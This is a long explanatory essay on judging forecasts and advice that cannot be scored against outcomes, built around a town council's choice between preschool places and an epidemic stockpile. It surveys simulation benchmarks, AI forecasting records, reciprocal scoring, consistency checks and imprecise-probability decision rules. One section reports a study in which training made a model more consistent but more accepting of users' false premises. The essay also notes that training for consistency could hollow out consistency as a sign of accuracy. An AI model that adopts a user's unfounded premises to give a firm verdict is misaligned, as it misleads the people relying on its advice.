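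The superforecasters' win is some evidence that skill at predicting real events carries over to counterfactuals in a game. Anyone who chooses an adviser by her simulation scores is relying on skill carrying over from the game to the real world, which the first round didn't test. The teams also differed in selection, experience and method, so we can't tell from their scores which of these mattered.

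Researchers had published no results when Quartz described the round in 2020. In *Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?*, Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock (2021) wrote that work in simulated worlds had reinforced earlier findings that top forecasters are well calibrated. For real history, they had to use the weaker test of how much a changed past would alter experts' beliefs. They estimated that if Taiwan had spent more on defence, the experts most worried about China would put the chance of it lashing out militarily within ten years at 32% rather than 39%, but nobody can check whether that 7-point fall is the right size.

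### Weighting a team by its record

If Tetlock is right that factual accuracy is some evidence of counterfactual accuracy, a team might improve its counterfactual forecasts by giving more weight to members who do well on factual questions. *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'*, a small conference poster from FOCUS by Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, tested this. Each team of three studied one of five simulations, including the games Stratego and Hanabi, and answered 18 questions about three counterfactual scenarios.

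Weighting members by factual accuracy gave the team a slightly worse score (by 0.0019) than a plain average did. Using each person's earlier forecast as well as their later one helped most, improving the score by 0.0066. Giving more weight to members who had followed the prescribed process improved it by 0.0052.

The poster doesn't report the number of teams or any significance tests, so chance could explain all of these differences. Weighting by factual accuracy might also fail even if Tetlock is right, because averaging three forecasts cancels some of the individual errors and unequal weights lose part of that benefit. If three members are equally good and their errors are independent, weights of a half, a quarter and a quarter give an expected squared error 12.5% larger than equal weights do. Factual accuracy could therefore be a weak sign of counterfactual accuracy and still not be worth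 using as a weight.

### ForecastBench-Sim

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) used a similar method to test language models. The benchmark, released in June 2026, is based on Freeciv, an open-source strategy game modelled on Civilization. Computer players played 11 games, and the researchers froze each one at turn 60. A forecaster gets a report on the frozen game, with maps and a history of each civilisation's treasury, cities and technologies, and predicts what happens between 30 and 210 turns later.

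There are 4,655 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the Komi civilisation will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. Another 2,310 questions are continuous, such as how many cities the Komi will have. For these, the forecaster gives five percentiles, so that, for example, the outcome should fall below the 10th percentile 10% of the time. The continuous score in effect adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold. Since all the questions come from 11 games, one war can decide many answers.

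The nine models that Lee and colleagues examined most closely made almost no mistakes when asked about turn 60 itself, so they could read the reports. Their average error on continuous questions rose 4.8-fold, from 0.134 at 30 turns ahead to 0.639 at 210. On yes-or-no questions, their average Brier score was 0.205 at 30 turns ahead, 0.287 at 150 and 0.264 at 210. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25, so the models did worse than that on average at 150 and 210 turns.

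Ten volunteers answered 24 of the continuous questions, and their averaged forecasts did no better than spreading the probability evenly across the possible answers (0.154 compared with 0.152).

To score counterfactual claims, Lee and colleagues copy the saved game, change one thing and play on. One change switched a civilisation's government to a republic, and another added 500 gold to its treasury. Because the researchers impose the change, it doesn't reveal anything else about the world, whereas a real mask mandate does. On average, all nine models did better on the altered games when they knew about the change. The gains ranged from 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and from 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

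A model might change its forecast just because a question contains an "if". Lee and colleagues checked this by giving Claude Opus 4.5 a placebo, a condition that changed nothing. Its Brier score was 0.165 with the placebo, 0.169 with no condition, and 0.360 with the real switch to a republic. The model was therefore responding to the content of the condition, but 0.360 is a bad score. The switch may have made the game harder to predict, or the model may have misjudged what a republic does. The placebo test covered only one model and one of the two changes, and the researchers describe their work on interventions as a demonstration.

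The games also produce plenty of disasters. A companion paper, *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026), reports that treasuries fell more than 40% from their peak in 91% of worlds. The forecasts didn't allow for this, and at 180 to 210 turns about half of treasury outcomes were below the stated 10th percentile. But these collapses were common, and a model that underestimates them might do better or worse at estimating a 2% risk. Researchers could test that by simulating rarer disasters and running enough games to see them.

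### A weakness that also appeared in real data

Models with higher scores on a general capability index made better continuous forecasts at 30 turns (correlation 0.67) but worse ones at 210 turns (correlation −0.42). On yes-or-no questions about the same games, they did better.

Merrill and colleagues traced this to growth that speeds up and then stops. More capable models were quicker to extrapolate the growth, so their 90th percentiles were far too high once it ended. A yes-or-no question about a single threshold doesn't measure whether a forecast was too high by a factor of two or a thousand. To isolate the cause, the researchers simulated epidemics that grew exponentially until a public-health measure ended them, and compared these with series that grew linearly before a sudden fall. They then looked for the same pattern in real data. A negative number means that more capable models made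 worse continuous forecasts.

| Data | Correlation between capability and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Simulated epidemics | −0.62 |
| Simulated straight-line growth, then a fall | +0.61 |
| Covid-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 |
| US house prices, 36 months ahead | −0.67 |
| Prices in 12 hyperinflations | −0.59 |
| US measles cases, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |
| US influenza, recent seasons | +0.14 (not significant) |

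The researchers picked the covid, housing and hyperinflation data because the growth had ended, which makes those results less surprising. The measles data are a fairer test because they cover all 35 seasons from 1928 to 1962. The pattern didn't appear in the influenza data, possibly because influenza outbreaks overshoot less.

Telling the models what the numbers represented helped only sometimes. When told the country and starting date of the covid data, the more capable models did better again, but naming the hyperinflations made no difference. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model tested, wrote that Brazil might stabilise its currency, but then extrapolated the trend and gave estimates about seven million times too high. More capable models released since then may not share this weakness.

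This is good evidence that a simulation can reveal a problem that also exists outside it. A council using an AI adviser on epidemics could reasonably check the adviser's high-end estimates extra carefully. But the council also wants to know whether the adviser that does best in a game will do best in the town, and a tendency across many models doesn't show that.

### Whether skill in a game carries over

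A forecaster who does well at Freeciv may have learned only how that game works. The rules stay the same, the computer players follow fixed programs, and she can study as many games as she likes. But nobody has written down the rules of the council's town, and its people can change their behaviour in ways not seen in any earlier case. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that skill on their benchmark may not transfer to worlds with adaptive, human-like opponents.

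A more realistic simulation has the same problem, because its builder still has to decide how often the town's epidemics start. If the builder sets the yearly chance at 0.1% and the real chance is 0.5%, a forecaster who agrees with the builder will get an excellent score while underestimating the real risk by a factor of five. The score measures how well she works out what follows from the builder's assumptions, but the council's decision depends on whether those assumptions are true.

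Tetlock argues for some transfer because in Civilization, as in the real world, many causes affect one another, some events are hard to reverse, and chance plays a part. His interviewer, Robert Wiblin, added that forecasters have to reduce real events to something about as simple as a game board anyway. Tetlock thought this was fair but called the step from the game to the world "complicated". In an earlier interview, 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, he said that training in one area has modest effects in others, and advised people to practise on questions close to the ones they care about.

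A programme called Ground Truth tested what researchers can do when they don't know a simulation's rules. Teams of social scientists studied four simulated societies, then tried to explain their causes, predict events and recommend policies. *What can simulation test beds teach us about social science?* (Naugle, Krofcheck and colleagues, 2022) reports that no team ever found more than 27% of the true causal links. In the last two rounds of a simulation of urban life, the two main teams found only 11% to 17% of the links. At most 35% of their predictions fell within the acceptable range, but all of their policy recommendations did. This suggests that people can sometimes give acceptable advice about a world they understand poorly, although the policy test may just have been easier.

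The most direct evidence on transfer comes from comparing language models' scores in Freeciv with their scores on ForecastBench, which asks about real events. Across 30 models, the rank correlation on yes-or-no questions is 0.43. It is 0.63 for questions 30 turns ahead but only 0.17 at 150 turns. General ability could explain much of this, because the capability index has a correlation of 0.48 with the Freeciv scores and 0.68 with the ForecastBench scores. The standard formula for removing its influence gives

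(0.43 − 0.48 × 0.68) ÷ √((1 − 0.48²) × (1 − 0.68²)) ≈ 0.16.

This figure is rough because the three correlations come from slightly different sets of models, and with about 30 models it is indistinguishable from zero. Someone who already knows how capable a model is would therefore learn little from its Freeciv score about how well it forecasts real events. The comparison also doesn't test whether skill at counterfactuals carries over, because ForecastBench asks ordinary questions about the future.

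### Evidence that would show transfer

Researchers could rank forecasters by their counterfactual accuracy in simulations, then ask them to predict the results of real randomised trials before anyone has seen those results. A lottery for preschool places, for example, would let researchers score predictions for children with and without a place. The simulation scores would be useful if adding them to measures of general ability and ordinary forecasting records better predicted accuracy on the trials. If the correlation after accounting for those two measures were 0.3, the researchers would need about 85 forecasters for an 80% chance of detecting it.

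Researchers could more easily test whether skill carries over between simulations with different rules. If a forecaster's rank in Civilization V doesn't predict her rank in PurplePox, it probably doesn't predict how well she would forecast events in a real town either. Changing a game's rules partway through, without telling the forecasters, would make the test harder and more like real life. To find out whether practice helps, researchers could give it to a randomly chosen half of a group of advisers and compare the two halves on real trials.

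Computer models that project the results of several policies need similar tests, because usually only one policy goes ahead. *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds* (Howerton, 2025) uses a simulation to compare three ways of estimating a model's error in the scenarios that didn't happen.

Severe epidemics are too rare for any of these comparisons with real outcomes, but a simulation can still expose particular mistakes. Suppose an adviser learns that the yearly chance of an epidemic in a simulated town is 0.15% and puts the 20-year chance at 1%. The right answer is about 3%, so the council has a reason to distrust her figure for the real town. If she gets it right, the council still needs to know whether the yearly chance in its own town is close to 0.15%.

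## Track records, agreement and consistency as substitutes for an outcome

The council can't use a simulation to find out how likely an epidemic is in the real town, so it has to get that figure from somebody. Without waiting until 2046, it could trust the adviser whose other forecasts have come true, look for a figure on which skilled forecasters agree, or reject any adviser whose probabilities contradict one another.

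### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about threats from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Some questions concerned the next few years and others ran to 2100, partly to find out whether people who are accurate about the near future hold distinctive views about catastrophe. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 38 of the 172 questions had answers by mid-2025.

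Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that chance could easily produce. Educated members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants failed to beat two rules that require no expertise, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

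Nearly everybody underestimated AI. The table gives the average probability that each group assigned to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
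| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate technology, so these results don't show that experts are better guides to fast-moving technology in general. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the true figure was $7.50. In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did.

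The AI result has held up since. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters were again among those who underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. So a superforecaster's general record is a poor reason to prefer her view on AI.

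### Accurate about next year, divided about 2100

The institute found no significant correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of catastrophic risk by 2100, and all the correlations were close to zero. A sample of 169 people is usually large enough to detect a correlation of 0.3, but a score from 38 questions contains a good deal of luck, which pulls any correlation towards zero. The best forecasters were on both sides of the argument about existential risk, so siding with them would not have settled it.

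A significant correlation might not have settled it either. The no-change rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. As *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) points out, until a catastrophe happens, a forecaster who gives it almost no chance will outscore one who correctly gives it 2%. So the people with the best short-run scores could be those who underestimate rare disasters.

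The tournament's organisers suspected that some of the long-range estimates were not careful forecasts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's mind in four months of discussion, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments. They suggest that people look harder for evidence that confirms their views when they are less at risk of an embarrassing score. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI gave particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not short-range ones.

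That pattern also has a more innocent explanation. Someone who expects the danger to come from AI systems that don't exist yet should have ordinary views about the next two years and alarming ones about the next eighty. The worried participants also overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts were, but they could be mistaken about other people's opinions and still have been right about AI. The superforecasters, who were less worried about AI, did worse on the AI benchmarks, so the short-run results don't favour them either.

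Some tournament questions will have answers in 2030, which will provide the first evidence of accuracy over five to eight years. The 25-year study of nuclear weapons and borders suggests that forecasting skill can last that long on some topics, but we can't tell from it which topics those will be.

### AI forecasters catch up

AI systems now have forecasting track records. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares their forecasts of real events with those of superforecasters. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from the superforecasters' median. The best was from Cassi AI, and others were from xAI and Google DeepMind. Less than a year earlier, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the institute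 had put the superforecasters ahead by 0.017 Brier points and expected parity in November 2026.

Metaculus has found much the same in its own contest. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference far from statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals' lead was 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

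ForecastBench compares superforecasters with the newest models only indirectly. The superforecasters last made predictions for it in 2024, so the two groups have answered none of the same questions, and the institute has to adjust the scores for question difficulty. It plans a new round with superforecasters.

Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. On these, forecasters see the current market price and can do well by repeating it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that by 11 August, 442 forecasters had scored worse than the price they were given, and none had reliably beaten it. The two that came closest were a Cassi system and the superforecasters' median. Good Judgment, which has a stake in the matter because it sells human forecasts, points out in *Not So Fast* that the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994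 with the prices it saw. Using a good price is sensible, and it partly explains why humans and machines score alike. But there is no market price for a counterfactual such as the share of the town's children who would otherwise have gone without preschool.

A program generates the other half of the benchmark's questions from data series such as share prices and economic statistics. AI systems matched the superforecasters on these in May 2026. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) argues that such questions give AI its largest advantage, because they come with databases and quick feedback. The council's questions come with no databases or quick feedback.

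In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) takes it as settled that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, and asks how far that success extends to other kinds. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions ("if the Democrats win, will the stock market crash?") than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to thought AI had improved since then but was still behind the top superforecasters.

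One proposal for causal questions is to have the AI forecast each combination of background conditions separately. This would correct the error in the mask markets if the conditions included the severity of the wave. Ten yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human panel but easy for an AI. Alexander knows of no study of how well this method works.

### Grading forecasters against each other

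Researchers can grade a forecast against other people's forecasts even if the question will never have an answer. Reciprocal scoring divides skilled forecasters into two teams that can't communicate and rewards each forecaster for coming close to the other team's median forecast.

Suppose two teams of three estimate the chance of a severe epidemic in the town within 20 years. Team A's members say 2%, 3% and 7%. Team B's members say 3%, 4% and 5%, so their median is 4%. Measured against that median, the member of Team A who said 3% gets a penalty of (0.03 − 0.04)² = 0.0001, and the one who said 7% gets 0.0009. The council can award the prizes the same day instead of waiting 20 years.

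The method relies on each forecaster's expectations about the others. If she thinks the other team is careful and well informed, she should expect its median to be close to the truth, so her best guess about the median is also her best guess about the epidemic. But forecasters could also match each other on an answer that takes less work. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes three people who must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and who win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each of these answers is stable, because if two people choose it, the third does best to match them.

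If Anna always does the serious work, however, and Bob and Charlie know that someone in the group does, then 500 million is the only stable answer. This assumes that everyone who works hard enough will reach the same figure, which is plausible for an arithmetic problem but less plausible for a forecast of pandemics over a century.

A forecaster might also hold back something she knows because she doubts the other team knows it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams for this reason. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%.

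### How well reciprocal scoring worked

In their first study, Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers could be checked. In early June 2021 they recruited 1,479 people online, of whom 1,284 passed the checks for attention and effort. Each person predicted ten quantities for 30 June, such as covid cases, temperatures and oil prices. The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. One competed for $100 prizes on their Brier scores, and another on how close their predictions came to those of 17 superforecasters who answered the same questions. The third entered a lottery for the prizes whatever they predicted. The table gives errors relative to the lottery group's average, in standard deviations, so lower is better.

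| Group | People | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 433 | −0.34 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 |
| Brier scoring | 423 | −0.53 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 |

Reciprocal scoring did significantly better than the lottery and about as well as Brier scoring, but the study was too small to show that reciprocal and Brier scoring are equally good. With standard errors of about 0.05 in each group, Brier scoring could really be better by 0.15, which is most of its advantage over the lottery. Brier scoring did slightly better on a second measure, which used five percentiles of each forecast. That difference is hard to interpret because the measure isn't a proper score. It adds up the squared distances between each percentile and the outcome, so a forecaster minimises her expected penalty by giving the same number five times.

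A larger reservation is that the superforecasters on the panel expected to be scored against real outcomes, so participants who tried to match them were matching people who were trying to get the right answer. On a question with no outcome, the panel could only try to match other forecasters.

The second study addressed such questions. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen top forecasters each spent two weeks estimating American covid deaths, first as things stood and then under 11 policies and two combinations of policies. They had to assume that each policy began immediately, so that they would not treat a mandate as a sign of a worse pandemic. The teams ranked the policies for 2020 in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83. They expected a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to prevent the most deaths, over 40,000 that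 year.

Later research gave the ranking mixed support. A study of 114 areas in Europe also found that limits on large gatherings did relatively little. But the forecasters rated the stay-at-home order the best single policy, and several later studies found only weak evidence that such orders worked. The orders in those studies were often looser than the one the forecasters rated.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

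Each forecast is the sum of the truth, an error that all the forecasters share, and the forecaster's own error. Subtracting the other team's median removes both the truth and the shared error, so a shared error of any size has no effect on anybody's reciprocal score. Karger and colleagues' proof that honest forecasts are best assumes that each person's information is right on average, which means the shared error is zero.

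If the true chance of an epidemic is 5% and everyone on both teams says 1%, everyone gets a perfect score. A lone forecaster who correctly says 5% gets a penalty of 0.0016.

The covid study allows a test of this, because its forecasts without any new policy could be compared with what happened. The combined median for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the official count was just under 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, and nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. A forecaster who had said 379,000 for 2020 would have lost money for being about 100,000 away from her colleagues. The 2020 miss was not extreme, since the outcome was close to the forecasters' 75th percentile and one outcome in four should be above that. But the forecasts were too low in both years. Although the teams didn't communicate, they read the same published models and the same news.

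The error may not have changed the ranking of the policies. If every estimate was too low by the same proportion, a mask mandate that the forecasters thought would save 30,000 lives would have saved about 41,000, and the order of the policies would be the same. A council that wants to know which of two programmes does more good can therefore learn something from agreement among forecasters, even when they share a mistake about the size of the problem. A shared mistake could more easily change the town's decision, which depends on whether one number is above 2%.

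*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) calls reciprocal scores, which are based on agreement, a "silver standard" and advises caution in using them. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose asking for a reciprocal forecast alongside every long-range question that will eventually have an answer, so that researchers can learn over time how closely reciprocal scores match scores based on outcomes. They would trust reciprocal scores only where these are shown to reduce noise or bias, or to predict measurable outcomes.

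In the meantime, reciprocal scoring can favour one side of a dispute regardless of which side is right. The tournament participants most worried about AI overestimated other people's forecasts, so they would tend to lose points even if they were right about AI.

### Probabilities that can't all be right

Some mistakes are visible without an outcome or a second forecaster. Suppose an adviser gives three figures for the town:

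- a 1.2% chance of a severe epidemic in the next ten years
- a 1.2% chance of one in the ten years after that, if the first ten are quiet
- a 1.5% chance of at least one in the whole 20 years

The first two figures imply a 20-year chance of 0.012 + 0.988 × 0.012, or about 2.4%. At least one of the three figures must be wrong, and it matters which, because the council should buy the stockpile if the chance is 2.4% and the preschool places if it is 1.5%.

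Contradictory probabilities can also cost a forecaster money. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a forecaster who puts the chances of a Democratic win and a Republican win in a presidential election at 60% each. If she is willing to trade at those odds, someone can sell her two tickets for 60 cents each, one that pays $1 if the Democrats win and one that pays $1 if the Republicans win. She spends $1.20 and gets back at most $1.

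Her Brier score is also worse than it needed to be. Whichever party wins, her two penalties add up to 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. If she had said 50% for each, they would have added up to 0.50. For any contradictory set of probabilities, some consistent set gets a lower Brier penalty whatever happens. So we can know before anyone votes that she could have done better.

Passing a consistency test is much weaker evidence of accuracy than failing one is of error. An adviser who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% for each of two decades and 0.2% for the full twenty years is consistent, but if the real chance over the twenty years is 2.4%, her estimate is too low by a factor of 12.

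### Consistency checks for language models

Paleka and colleagues automated these tests. Their program takes a forecasting question, writes logically related ones, and puts each to the model separately. In one of the ten kinds of check, the chances that an event will and won't happen must add up to 100%. In another, the chance of P times the chance of Q given P must equal the chance of both.

They measure the size of a contradiction by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts under a standard set of market rules. If x is the stated chance of an event and y is the stated chance that it won't happen, the profit is

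−2 × ln(√(x(1 − y)) + √((1 − x)y)).

This score is zero when x and y add up to 1. For 50% and 60% it is about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues use as the threshold for failing a check, because a forecaster's answers always vary a little between attempts. That tolerance is reasonable for elections but too generous for the council. An adviser who puts the chance of an epidemic at 1% and the chance of no epidemic at 97% has in effect given an epidemic both a 1% and a 3% chance. Those figures are on opposite sides of the 2% threshold, but her score is only about 0.005, so she passes.

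To find out whether consistency predicts accuracy, the researchers tested eight models, with and without step-by-step reasoning, on questions that had since been answered. They used 242 questions from forecasting sites and 1,000 that a model had written from news articles. A positive correlation in the table means models whose forecasts were less consistent were less accurate.

| Measure | Forecasting sites | News articles |
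|---|---|---|
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| P, Q given P, and both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| An event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Errors on MMLU, for comparison | 0.55 | 0.38 |

Consistency predicted accuracy slightly better than a general test of knowledge did. With so few models, the difference could be luck, and part of the correlation exists because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. The checks also differ a lot. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes the check on opposites perfectly but fails the one on P and Q, because 50% of 50% is 25%, not 50%. That may be why the second check predicted accuracy better.

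Despite the correlation, removing contradictions does not necessarily make a forecaster more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested this with a program that asks a model several related questions and adjusts the answers until they are consistent. The model became more consistent on the checks that the program corrected, but it didn't reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy. The researchers warn that if developers train models to be consistent, consistency could stop being a sign of accuracy.

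They have also published 3,000 checks on questions that will have answers by the end of 2028. Anyone can run these checks now and find out in two years whether the models with the most consistent forecasts were also the most accurate. That would extend the evidence from a few months to a few years, still far short of the council's 20 years.

### Firmer verdicts on the user's premises

Researchers test the consistency of moral advice by checking, for instance, whether a model changes its verdict when they reorder the options. The order shouldn't affect the verdict. In October 2026 a team at Google DeepMind showed that a model can improve on this test without getting better at moral judgement.

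In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) asked whether a model that learns to argue well also learns to judge well. They took 156 dilemmas from four classic novels and had a small model, Gemma-4 4B, argue each one from five ethical standpoints, such as utilitarianism and Kantian ethics. For each dilemma and standpoint, the model wrote eight answers, compared them in pairs, and was rewarded for the ones it judged better. The researchers then tested the model on three sets of problems it had not trained on.

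| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes with the order of the options (ambiguous cases) | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a personal problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story, from both sides of a conflict | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable from five | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model changed its verdict less than half as often as before, and it hedged far less. But it accepted users' framing more often, and it agreed with both sides of the same quarrel almost as often as before. It also did slightly worse on the fables, the only one of these tests with a clear right answer.

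The study covers one small model, and the researchers trained each version only once. The figures for framing are the least certain, because the model graded its own answers. A larger model regraded them and also found an increase of 4.3 percentage points, but the two models often disagreed about individual answers, and nobody checked either against human graders. The results for order, quarrels and fables did not need a model to grade them.

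The effect didn't require training. When De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues showed the original model four worked examples, its verdicts changed with the order of the options only 2.1% of the time, and it sided with both parties less often. It also accepted the user's framing in 29% of cases. The researchers suggest that a model pressed for a verdict needs a premise to base it on, and the easiest one to find is in the question. They haven't tested this explanation directly.

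If they are right, it matters a great deal for premises that nobody can score. Suppose a councillor asks a model, "Since 40% of these children would otherwise miss preschool, should we fund the places or the stockpile?", when the true figure is 20%. A model that accepts the 40% can give the same firm answer whichever option comes first, so reversing the order will not expose the error.

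## Giving and using advice whose premises cannot be scored

An adviser can make a figure like the 40% easier to challenge by listing her factual premises before she gives her recommendation. For each premise, she says what it is based on, gives a best estimate and a plausible range, and works out the value at which her recommendation would change, with the other premises held at their best estimates.

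Suppose the town's adviser puts the 20-year chance of a severe epidemic at 3%. The stockpile is then worth 0.03 × 10,000 = 300 units and the preschool places are worth 200, so she recommends the stockpile. Her list might look like this:

| Factual premise | Basis | Best estimate | Plausible range | Recommendation changes at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of children who would otherwise go without preschool | Comparison with similar towns, by a method that came within 10 points in lotteries elsewhere | 40% | 30% to 50% | 60% |
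| Lifetime gain per child | Surrogate index based on test scores | 0.5 units | 0.25 to 1 | 0.75 |
| Units the stockpile saves in a severe epidemic | Manufacturers' claims | 10,000 | 5,000 to 10,000 | about 6,700 |
| Chance of a severe epidemic in 20 years | Median of a panel of forecasters | 3% | 0.5% to 6% | 2% |

The council can spend less time on the 40%, because no figure in its plausible range would change the recommendation by itself, whereas any of the other three premises could. Premises can also reverse the recommendation together. For example, if 50% of the children would otherwise go without preschool and each gains 0.6 units, the places are worth 300 units and the two options tie, though neither change alone would produce a tie. The break-even probability of an epidemic would be 10% if every other premise took the value in its range that most favours preschool, and 0.75% if they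 all took the least favourable values.

Moral premises belong on a separate list because they can also reverse the recommendation, as counting benefits to young children double would. The adviser can then tell the council to buy the stockpile if it believes the chance of an epidemic is above 2%, and add that she believes the chance is 3% but can't prove it. A councillor who disagrees knows to argue about the chance of an epidemic.

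The ranges are also judgements, and an adviser can make her advice look safer than it is by giving narrow ones. The council can partly guard against this by asking her for ranges on questions it can score. If she says she is 90% sure of each range, about nine in ten should contain the right answer.

### When the range includes both answers

The plausible chances of an epidemic range from 0.5% to 6%, so the expected value of the stockpile ranges from 50 to 600 units, compared with 200 for the places. There are several ways to choose between the two.

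If the council goes by the single best estimate of 3%, it buys the stockpile. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, defends the underlying view that a perfectly rational person always has exact probabilities, even when the evidence is vague. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* gives a version of his argument. A bookmaker offers two bets, one after the other, on a coin that may be biased. One bet loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and the other does the reverse, so taking both guarantees $5. But someone whose probability for heads is the whole range from 0% to 100% has no clear reason to take either bet by itself, so she could refuse both and miss the guaranteed $5.

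Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that people who use probability ranges can still make reasonable sequences of decisions. Others found a decision rule for ranges that forbids refusing both bets, and Elga acknowledged this in an erratum.

The main objection to using a single estimate is that the evidence may not determine it. The ordinary average of 0.5% and 6% is 3.25%, which favours the stockpile. Their geometric mean, which some people prefer for estimates that differ by a large factor, is about 1.7%, which favours the places. The ordinary average is right if 0.5% and 6% are equally likely to be the true chance, but the adviser may have no reason to think they are.

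A cautious council might instead find each option's lowest expected value across the range of plausible probabilities and pick the option whose lowest value is highest. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares this rule, called Γ-maximin, with several others.

The rule's recommendation here depends on what the council counts. If it counts only the good each option adds, the stockpile's worst case is a 0.5% chance of an epidemic, which makes the stockpile worth 50 units, so the rule favours the places. If the council counts everything that happens to the town, including the 10,000 units that an epidemic would destroy without a stockpile, the worst case is a 6% chance. Funding the places then gives 200 − 600 = −400 units and buying the stockpile gives 0, so the rule favours the stockpile. Most cautious people probably have the second calculation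 in mind. The main objection to it is that the decision then depends entirely on the top of the range, which is among the least reliable numbers on the list. If the adviser had put the top at 1.9%, the rule would have favoured the places.

The council could also accept that the evidence doesn't settle the matter and treat both options as permissible. The Effective Altruism Forum post *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* describes such a rule, called maximality. Under this rule, you prefer one option to another only if it has the higher expected value on every probability in your set, and you may choose any option unless you prefer another to it. The places have the higher expected value at 0.5% and the stockpile does at 6%, so the council may choose either.

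Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, contrast maximality with E-admissibility, which requires an option to be best at some probability in the range. The rules can disagree when there are three options. Suppose the council could split the money, and half a stockpile would save 4,800 units in an epidemic. If p is the chance of an epidemic, the split is worth 100 + 4,800p. At 2% that is 196 units, less than the 200 from either full option, and the split isn't best at any other probability either, so E-admissibility rules it out. But the split beats the places when p is above about 2.1% and beats the stockpile when p is below about 1.9%. Neither full option beats it across the whole range, so maximality permits it.

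Critics usually complain that permissive rules leave people without guidance just when they need it. In the town, the decision might go to whichever side lobbied harder. Defenders answer that if the evidence doesn't favour either option, a rule that picks one makes it look as if it does.

Some people prefer an option that does tolerably well whatever the probability turns out to be. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) calls this robust satisficing. The council decides what outcome is good enough, then looks for the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances. Suppose the most useful supplies come first, so that half a stockpile saves 7,000 units rather than 4,800, and the council will tolerate falling up to 100 units short of the best option. The places fall 400 units short at a 6% chance, and the stockpile falls 150 short at 0.5%. The split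 is never more than 80 units short, so only the split is good enough across the whole range.

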